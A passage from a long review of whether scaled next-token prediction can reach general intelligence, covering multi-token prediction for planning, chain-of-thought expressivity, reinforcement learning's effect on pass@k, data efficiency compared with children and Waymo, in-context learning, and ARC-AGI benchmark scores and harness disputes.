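*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a later version of the experiment. With two arms of five nodes, accuracy under ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used, and larger models did no better. Training the model to predict two tokens ahead raised accuracy to 100%. They also tested Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, and 3-SAT, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so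 that a set of logical conditions all hold.

| Task | Trained on the next token | Trained on several tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed graph | 50% | 100% (two tokens) |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 64.9% (seven tokens) |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 87.5% (seven tokens) |

All these models wrote their answers one token at a time during the test, so the fault was in the training, not in producing text token by token. On graphs that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work, models with ordinary training did learn to plan, and larger models and more data improved the results.

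### How general is the failure?

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same thing would happen in richer tasks such as writing stories, where an author may have to plan a backstory before setting up the conflict it will later help resolve. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues against this because small changes make the puzzle learnable with ordinary next-token training. Three such changes are replacing some tokens of the correct prefix at random, varying the length of the arms, and sometimes asking for a path to a point partway along an arm. Each gives the model easier versions of the same problem to learn from.

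Frydenlund also doubts that planning is the hard part. In one variant, the model first had to list the arms in order, giving the first and last node of each. It could produce the right first node but not the matching last node, although finding that node requires only following links, with no choice to make. His methods work on small graphs but fail as the graphs grow, so they show that a model can learn the task through next-token training, but not that it can do so at scale.

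The puzzle is also unusual because it gives the model a completely new graph each time, whereas an LLM's knowledge of the world is mostly in its parameters. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), models memorised the links of one huge graph, then had to find paths to goals that had not appeared in the path-finding examples. This time next-token training succeeded, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, even when the difficult first choice was the only path-finding token used in training. The models had stored the nodes of each arm close together in their internal map, so a model could pick whichever first node was nearest to the goal instead of doing as many as ten look-ups in sequence.

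Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the same map in models trained on single links, without any paths. This is surprising under the compression argument, since a plain list of links would have been just as short and much quicker to learn. They have only a partial explanation, and the evidence comes from symbolic puzzles. But the result shows that next-token training can combine separate facts into a structure that none of the training examples contains.

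Some of the same researchers found a milder problem in open-ended tasks. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a joke about what shoes spies wear, with the punchline "sneakers". Whoever makes up the joke has to think of "sneakers" first, even though it comes last. In an abstract version, the model has to write two "children" followed by the "parent" they share. During training it can use another shortcut, identifying the parent from the two children.

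A model that chooses the parent first needs to learn only which children each parent has, while a model that doesn't must learn which children can follow which others. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that means learning roughly 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 links. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens together, the share of its outputs that were valid, new and not repeated rose nearly fivefold on this task and a similar one. They describe the weakness as a need for more data, not an impossibility, and expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows.

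*LightMTP* (2026) notes that predicting several tokens can interfere with predicting the next one, and that earlier work found it harmful in models below about three billion parameters. It proposes a lighter version that predicts a summary of the model's future internal states. Teoh and colleagues' method, in which a transformer predicts its next internal state, solved nearly 100% of the star-shaped graphs. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports gains on mazes and Sudoku from letting a model compute several steps ahead internally before it outputs a token. But *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models trained to predict several tokens may still learn shortcuts that bypass the rules of their environment.

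DeepSeek used multi-token prediction in its V3 model, according to Huang and colleagues. A limit on pure next-token training may therefore not limit the models that companies build. Whether models trained this way still count as scaled next-token prediction depends on how one defines the phrase.

### What do written steps add?

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, whether the problem is easy or hard. Suppose someone rearranges five cups 1,000 times and asks where each cup ended up. A model with 100 layers can't carry out the moves one after another in a single pass. It would need to combine many moves at once, and computer scientists widely believe that no network of fixed depth can do this for sequences of every length. A bigger model with more layers can handle longer sequences, but if they are right, some sequences will always be too long for it.

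If the model writes down the positions after every move, each step becomes easy because the model can read the last result and apply one more move. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers can solve problems of this kind if they write enough steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the number of steps matters. The first and last rows of the table come from a review, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

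| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | In nearly all known results, only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | 10 | Slightly more |
| About n | 1,000 | Also anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide by reading the input once |
| A power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | Every problem solvable in a number of steps that grows as a power of n |
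| Unlimited | No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

These results concern idealised transformers, and some rely on unproved conjectures about which problems are hard. The extra power comes from doing more steps in sequence. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains that a model can also gain this power by running its layers repeatedly, without writing out any tokens. Limited depth is thus a clear case of a limit that scaling alone cannot remove, but it has a simple remedy that keeps the same network.

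Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use written steps well. In the path-finding puzzle, the useful steps are the path in reverse. Frydenlund's models learned to write the path this way when he supplied that order as the target, but not when he rewarded them for listing the arm's nodes in any order. People often leave intermediate steps out of what they write, so a model that learns only from their text may never see the steps it needs. Reinforcement learning can reward steps that nobody has written down, as long as the model produces them at least occasionally.

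### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or select them?

Researchers test this by comparing a pretrained base model with the same model after reinforcement learning. They measure how many problems each model solves in one attempt and how many it solves at least once in k attempts (pass@k). An example with two problems and invented success rates shows why the two scores can rank the models differently.

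| | Base model, one attempt | Trained model, one attempt | Base model, 128 attempts | Trained model, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 5% | 60% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Average | 3.5% | 30% | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more useful in a single attempt but leave it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which tested openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128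 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest school arithmetic problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. They conclude that the training selected good reasoning that pretraining had already made possible.

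The researchers left open whether much longer training would change the result. In their runs, continuing the training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the score for 256 attempts fell. Having the model try each training problem 32 times instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher when both models were given many attempts.

Selection can still make new tasks possible in practice. Suppose a task has ten steps in a row and a base model gets each one right 5% of the time, so it completes the whole task about once in ten trillion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60% per step, the model will succeed about once in 165 attempts, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time. Pass@k on short problems can't measure this gain.

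*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports evidence that it does in models that use tools. As the number of attempts grew, the trained model's lead over the base model widened instead of disappearing. The training still worked by favouring some of the base model's existing strategies over others, and most of the improvement came from the model making better use of the information it retrieved. This suggests that whether an ability counts as new depends on whether we look at single steps or the whole task.

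*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to go beyond what the base model can do. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, has a teacher guide the model on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, both with one attempt per problem and with 256. But the teacher supplies information that the model didn't have, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would be enough. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

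Yue and colleagues' results give some support to the view that prediction alone is enough, because they indicate that most of the reasoning ability in these models comes from pretraining. But a solution that appears once in 50 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise it, and pretraining doesn't reward a model for choosing its best attempt. On present evidence, pretraining can supply many of the parts of general reasoning, but a reliable system needs further training or an outside checker.

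Another experiment by Yue and colleagues suggests that models can learn to reason better through next-token prediction when given worked examples, but that human text alone had not supplied enough of them. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. It learned to do so by imitating text, much as in pretraining, but DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train R1.

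## Must a general intelligence learn from little data and keep learning?

People learn from far less text than language models do, and they go on learning all their lives. A language model's weights (its parameters) normally stay fixed after training. An employee who makes a mistake on Monday can avoid it on Tuesday, but a model will probably repeat its mistake in the next conversation unless something outside the weights records the lesson.

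### How much experience people and machines need

By age three, a child has heard at most 30 to 40 million words, according to Frank's *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). By age 13, the total is still under 100 million, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training its larger model on 33 trillion. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times the upper limit for a 13-year-old.

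Children also get better at learning as they go. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank measured this with parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as follows:

odds ∝ age^κ

If κ were 1, every hour of speech would count equally, and a child of 22 months would have 1.1 times the odds of a child of 20 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at the lowest estimate, the older child's odds are about 2.7 times the younger child's. He then trained small GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ stayed around 1.

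The contrast is striking, but children and networks were measured differently. Parents report what children say, so κ also reflects improving speech, whereas Frank measured how well the networks predicted each word. Children's brains are also maturing as they learn. Frank notes that his evidence comes from fitting models to data, not from manipulating the causes.

Driving is the other popular comparison. Florida required one learner to drive for 50 supervised hours, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, by its own count. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said Waymo's autonomous total was above 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

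Those totals overstate the practice Waymo needed, because its system could already drive when it covered most of those miles. A better measure is the data Waymo had in February 2023, when its cars had just passed a million miles without a driver. It had data from tens of millions of miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation (Waymo, 2023). The road miles alone are more than 10,000 times the learner's 1,500 miles.

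Waymo's cars are also much safer than a new driver is likely to be. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the American insurers' research institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers, although the cars' overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than people's. The amount of data Waymo's driving software needs is evidence about machine learning in general rather than about next-token prediction, because the software is not a chatbot.

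### Is the comparison fair?

Evolution gave people a head start. Newborns minutes old prefer looking at blobs arranged like a face, as Transformer notes. But babies can learn whichever language they grow up with, and cars are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to drive, so people must inherit mostly a way of learning and some useful biases. Comparing part of pretraining to evolution doesn't explain why people with that inheritance need so few words to learn a language.

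Children also learn from much more than words. LeCun estimates that a child's eyes take in about as many bytes in four years as all public internet text contains, which undermines the claim that children learn from little data. Bytes are a crude measure, since much of what the eyes receive is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk. Even so, a 16-year-old learning to drive has had 16 years of practice judging distances and guessing where people will walk next. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats the comparison as illustrative only, because children's input is physical, interactive, and often directed at them.

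A language model also learns far more subjects than a child. To see how much of the gap this explains, researchers have trained models on amounts of text closer to a child's. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest, limits training text to 100 million words. One entry, a next-token model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 78.2% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Pythia-160m, a small model trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 74.4% on a test of the same name in *Reading Without a Reader*. Grammar therefore doesn't seem to require trillions of tokens. But the BabyLM model did barely better than guessing on pairs that tested knowledge of the world, scoring 51.7%.

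BabyLM's rules favored the models in one respect. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that the rules limited the amount of text but not how often a model could reread it, and this model went through its text ten times. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the data grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did.

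*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) tested part of the idea that parents' speech is unusually good teaching material, and found that the order in which children hear speech gave models no special advantage. It suggests that children may benefit from interacting with what they learn from. LLMs need more data than children partly because they learn about more subjects, but children still appear to learn more from each sentence.

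### Learning after training

Users care more about how quickly the finished model can learn something new than about what pretraining required. It can do so in three main ways.

| Method | Where the new information goes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within the prompt | The text the model is reading | Until the session ends or the prompt is full |
| Stored notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | Until someone deletes them |
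| Updating weights during use | The model's parameters | For one task, or permanently |

**Learning within the prompt**, or in-context learning, means picking up a task from examples or instructions without changing the weights. DeepSeek-V4 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, or roughly 770,000 words, which is within the range that children hear in a month. At that length, its larger version needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed. But *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrive, only as a future possibility.

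**Stored notes** last longer. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a method in which two agents, the Challenger and the Reasoner, each build up a short file of skills in ordinary language. The method then puts the Reasoner's file before the model's prompt on new tasks of that kind. GPT-6 Astra's notes on the rules of unfamiliar games serve a similar purpose. Notes take few resources and people can check them, but they suit lessons that can be put into words. Programmers found this limit in the 1970s, when they turned doctors' advice on spotting bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules and lost whatever the doctors couldn't explain.

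**Updating the weights** could capture such skills. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* describes a model that trains briefly on the material it is given before answering. On Chollet's ARC puzzles, the paper reports up to six times the accuracy of models given only ordinary extra training. A model with eight billion parameters solved 53.0% of the public validation set. These updates are temporary, so the model doesn't accumulate experience from one puzzle to the next.

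NVIDIA has developed a version for long documents, in which the model compresses what it reads into its weights by predicting the next token. The model thus uses next-token prediction to keep learning, which critics say language models can't do. Next-token prediction doesn't require fixed weights, which are a choice about how to run a model.

Making the changes permanent is harder. New training can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and a company would have to keep checking the safety of a model that changed every day. In 2026, widely used systems rely mainly on long prompts and stored notes, and their developers add new knowledge to the weights by training and releasing a new version.

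### Does a prompt teach a model or only retrieve something?

Chollet doubts that learning within the prompt is really learning. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, he describes an LLM as a database of millions of "vector programs", functions that training has stored in the network, though he calls this "only a mental model". In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction to rewrite works like a search key that fetches a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are that program's inputs. He allows that a model can blend neighbouring programs to produce more than training put in. But he argues that if a model understood requests, people wouldn't have to try different wordings to get a good answer.

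Suppose a model has trained only on rules that multiply a number by 2, 5 or 9. In a prompt, it is given two examples of a new rule, in which 1 becomes 6 and 2 becomes 12, and has to work out what 10 becomes. It will answer 60 if it learns the rule from the examples, but 50 if it applies the closest rule from its training, which is to multiply by 5.

Several studies support Chollet. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt, mostly by identifying which one it faces. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) found that models tend to apply functions learned in pretraining and struggle with tasks far from them. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that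 examples in a prompt often bring out memorised training data, and that when the examples helped, performance was closely correlated with memorisation. High scores on familiar test sets may therefore partly reflect memorisation, but this finding doesn't show how a model handles a task that was absent from training.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why training may favour retrieval. It trained a simple learner, called kernel regression, on problems like the multiplication example, but with several inputs and 16 training rules. With little data, the learner predicted according to the average rule. With more data, it came close to a general method that works for new rules. With still more, it memorised the 16 training rules. Memorising them is the best possible strategy for the training objective, because every training prompt uses one of them.

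Greater variety in training can reverse this. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers on similar problems. As the tasks became more diverse, the transformers switched from a specialised solution to one that worked across the whole space of tasks, including regions absent from training. Internet text is far more varied than the training data in any of these experiments, which gives some reason to expect LLMs to learn general methods, but problems about straight lines are very different from problems in law or medicine.

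Evidence from inside language models falls between the two views. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), a model forms an internal representation of a task as it reads examples. If researchers insert this representation while the model reads a prompt without examples, the model can then perform the task. The representation looks much like one of Chollet's vector programs. For tasks with several linked steps, however, it is more spread out, so it is less convincing to describe the process as a single look-up. Niu, Dutta and colleagues conclude in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) that learning within the prompt goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

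A model can also learn a new rule by retrieving a stored program. One such program could be "find the multiplier that fits these examples". A model that retrieved it would learn the new multiplier from the examples and answer 60. Chollet's criticism is therefore strongest against models whose stored programs are all narrow, and the experiments with varied tasks show that training can produce broader ones.

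### What researchers are building instead

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels. In simplified form, its loss is:

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what the system has observed, y is what follows, E is a network that turns each into a list of numbers, and P predicts the second list from the first. A system watching a street could learn to predict where a car will be while ignoring how the leaves flutter. E may learn to give the same list for every input, which makes the loss zero but the list useless, so designers need a way to prevent this.

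According to Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend this to world models that predict the effects of actions in many fields, including business planning. The robot result supports this approach for simple physical tasks. The broader plan is still unproven, because using such models to try out actions in advance works only for fairly short, specific tasks so far.

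Sutton wants systems to learn from the consequences of their own actions. He and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning in the 1980s, which updates a prediction as soon as a later one disagrees with it:

error = reward + γ·V(next situation) − V(present situation)

V is the reward that the system expects from a situation onwards, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 40% after the next moves. With γ at 1 and no reward yet, the error is −0.2, so the program lowers its estimate for the earlier position without waiting for the game to end. The brain's dopamine system appears to use the same method.

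Programs that learn by playing against themselves have surpassed the best people at chess and Go, but only after millions of games. Sutton's approach is therefore a good answer to the complaint that models stop learning, but a much weaker one to the complaint that they need too much data. It also has not yet produced a system with the breadth of an LLM. LeCun hopes that a world model would reduce the trial and error by letting a system test actions internally before taking them.

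Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. In the ARC experiment, for example, combining the model that trained on each puzzle with a method that searches for programs raised the score from 53.0% to 61.9%. The two methods evidently solved some different puzzles, but the experiment tested only one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show that a combined system would learn a job from little data.

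### Must understanding come from the physical world?

Some critics think no amount of text would be enough, however efficiently a model used it. In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that a general intelligence must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook, and that such problems can't be reduced to manipulating symbols. He thinks the Othello experiments, in which a network inferred the board from lists of moves, are a poor guide to whether text can teach a model about the world, because people can play Othello entirely with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way.

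Spiegel suspects that LLMs replace understanding with very elaborate grammar. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical but absurd, and people reject it because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it by learning a rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of things and seem to understand sizes without perceiving them.

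Defenders can reply with the compression argument. 10,000 objects form about 50 million pairs but have only 10,000 sizes. A model that learned roughly how big each object is could work out which is bigger in most pairs, while storing far less. Training would then favour something like knowledge of size, even from text alone. The model would at least give the right answer about two objects that no text had compared, though Spiegel could answer that having a number for size isn't the same as understanding it.

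The claim about symbols is also too broad. Waymo's cars drive using digital computers that turn camera images into numbers. Spiegel's examples show that words are a poor medium for driving or sweeping, but not that computation can't do either. He also objects to training on text, images and actions together. The internet supplied text and pictures in bulk, but no comparable store of physical experience exists, and he thinks models that process each kind of data separately lose the connections between them. He would have a system learn by acting, and use the same machinery for seeing and reading. Robots may well need this, but a definition of AGI that covers only mental work doesn't include sweeping floors.

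### Ability or expense?

Chollet's definition makes efficient learning part of intelligence. Under a definition based on performance, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 only add to the cost of training, which its developer pays once. If copies of the model did a million jobs, the training data would come to 33 million tokens per job, or about 25 million words, fewer than some three-year-olds have heard.

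Spreading the cost doesn't help when the data don't exist. If doctors have recorded only 50 cases of a new disease, developers can't buy data on a million more, and a lawyer applying a law passed yesterday can't wait for examples to accumulate online. A system that needs many examples to learn fails in such cases. Inefficient pretraining can be just an added expense, but a machine that has to cope with new situations must learn from the few examples it gets, and retain what it learned if the work lasts for months.

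## What have the ARC tests shown?

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2018 and 2019 to test whether a machine can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help with new puzzles. Solving them requires only ideas that Chollet believes people are born with, such as objects and simple geometry, and no language or school knowledge. ARC is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether language models can find principles in unfamiliar material.

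### A puzzle on a grid

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe one of the original puzzles. Every grid has three rows and three columns, and each row contains one grey cell. The position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row in the answer. If G is grey, a dot is black and a, b and c are three other colours, an example looks like this:

```
Input       Answer
. . G       c c c
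. G .       b b b
G . .       a a a
```

The solver sees a few such pairs, then a new grid. If the new grid's grey cells are on the left, the right and the left, the answer is a row of a, a row of c and another row of a. Nobody tells the solver that rows or positions matter. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and solvers usually get two attempts. People see coloured pictures, but language models normally receive the grid as digits from 0 to 9, one for each colour.

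### The record on grid puzzles

Chollet says in *Deep Learning with Python* that models trained only by pretraining grew about 50,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025. Their scores on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, rose from 0% to around 10%, or about two percentage points for every tenfold increase in scale.

A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85% on a private set of puzzles. The best entry scored about 54%, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). Chollet reports that all the top entries used test-time adaptation, meaning they searched for a solution or adjusted their parameters while working on each puzzle.

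In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 took a 100-puzzle ARC test and scored 76% at about $200 a puzzle. It scored 88% at over $20,000 a puzzle, or more than $2 million for the whole test. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set, although Chollet tells his readers that they would easily score above 95%.

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as ARC-AGI-1's but need more steps, and people took five minutes on average to solve one. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%, though Chollet's textbook gives higher early results, in the low double digits. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article in Alberto's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the model passed 90% on both tests at a negligible cost per puzzle. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to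 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. In one, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games come with no instructions, so the player must find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test models, and 55 private ones for competitions.

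The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people playing for the first time:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human figure is 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 4%. An AI that takes 10 gets full credit but no bonus. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

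*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, which allows a direct comparison between people and machines. But the count leaves out everything a model read or practised during training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

A model could therefore score 7.8% by finishing many levels slowly or a few levels efficiently, so the score isn't the share of games it solved. The first scores were easier to interpret because they were so low. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% and that ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions. With that limit, any finished level earns at least 4% of its full credit, so a model that scored below 1% must have left levels worth more than three quarters of the total credit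 unfinished.

ARC Prize has also changed the human baseline. At the launch, it was the second-best result among ten first-time players. In September 2026, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed the level, which is easier to match. ARC Prize also rescored the launch results, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.25% to the 0.50% shown in the table, the best launch score after rescoring.

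| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-2, 2019 | 0% | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4.5, 2025 | About 10% | — |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, December 2024 | 76% | About $200 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 with more computation | 88% | Over $20,000 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, May 2025 | 3.0% | — |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 92.5% | Negligible |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% | — |
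| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | — |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | About $475 per game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% | About $340 per game |

The costs per game are ARC Prize's totals, $26,098 and $18,817, divided by the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed, so Astra cost 19 to 27 times as much. ARC Prize points out that most of a person's fee pays for their time. The energy a person's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at electricity prices.

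In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

### Why one model has two scores

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company. Between requests, it keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how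 much reasoning the model does before it acts. The costs in the table are per game, to the nearest $5.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $680 | 98.4% | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $340 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $875 | 98.4% | $350 |
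| Low | 17.5% | $695 | 98.0% | $385 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $425 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Higher reasoning effort generally made the runs cheaper, probably because the model wasted fewer moves.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. Sol scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The second figure is nearly five times the first, but OpenAI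 wrote "tripled" in its title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

Chollet replied that settings are fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still rules out a harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, and an earlier experiment shows why. Using a handmade harness whose writers had supplied the strategy, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that was already known and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

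Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the 99.9% is fair evidence that a language model can discover rules, because general memory features contain no knowledge of the games and a person playing would also remember why they made their last move.

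### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also get a puzzle right for the wrong reason. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler problems based on ideas such as "inside and outside", and compared the models with people who had solved the same problems.

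In one puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the digit that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. That rule matched the examples only by coincidence, since the digits are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

In another task, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits and take the second smallest, and this time its answer was right.

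The researchers sorted the rules behind right answers into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples at all. The models in the table received the grids as digits and could run code.

| Solver | Problems answered correctly | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
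| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the right answers. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, but nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. o3 solved 55% of all problems with the intended rule. People solved between 54% and 68% that way, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones. The evidence that people relied less on accidental patterns is therefore stronger than the evidence that they found the intended rule more often.

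People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits, which make shortcuts based on arithmetic easier to take. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they were given digits. A model's stated rule also may not be the one it used, as when Claude described carrying the one. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the answer in more than 90% of the cases they checked, so the stated rules are reasonable evidence of how the models worked, but not proof.

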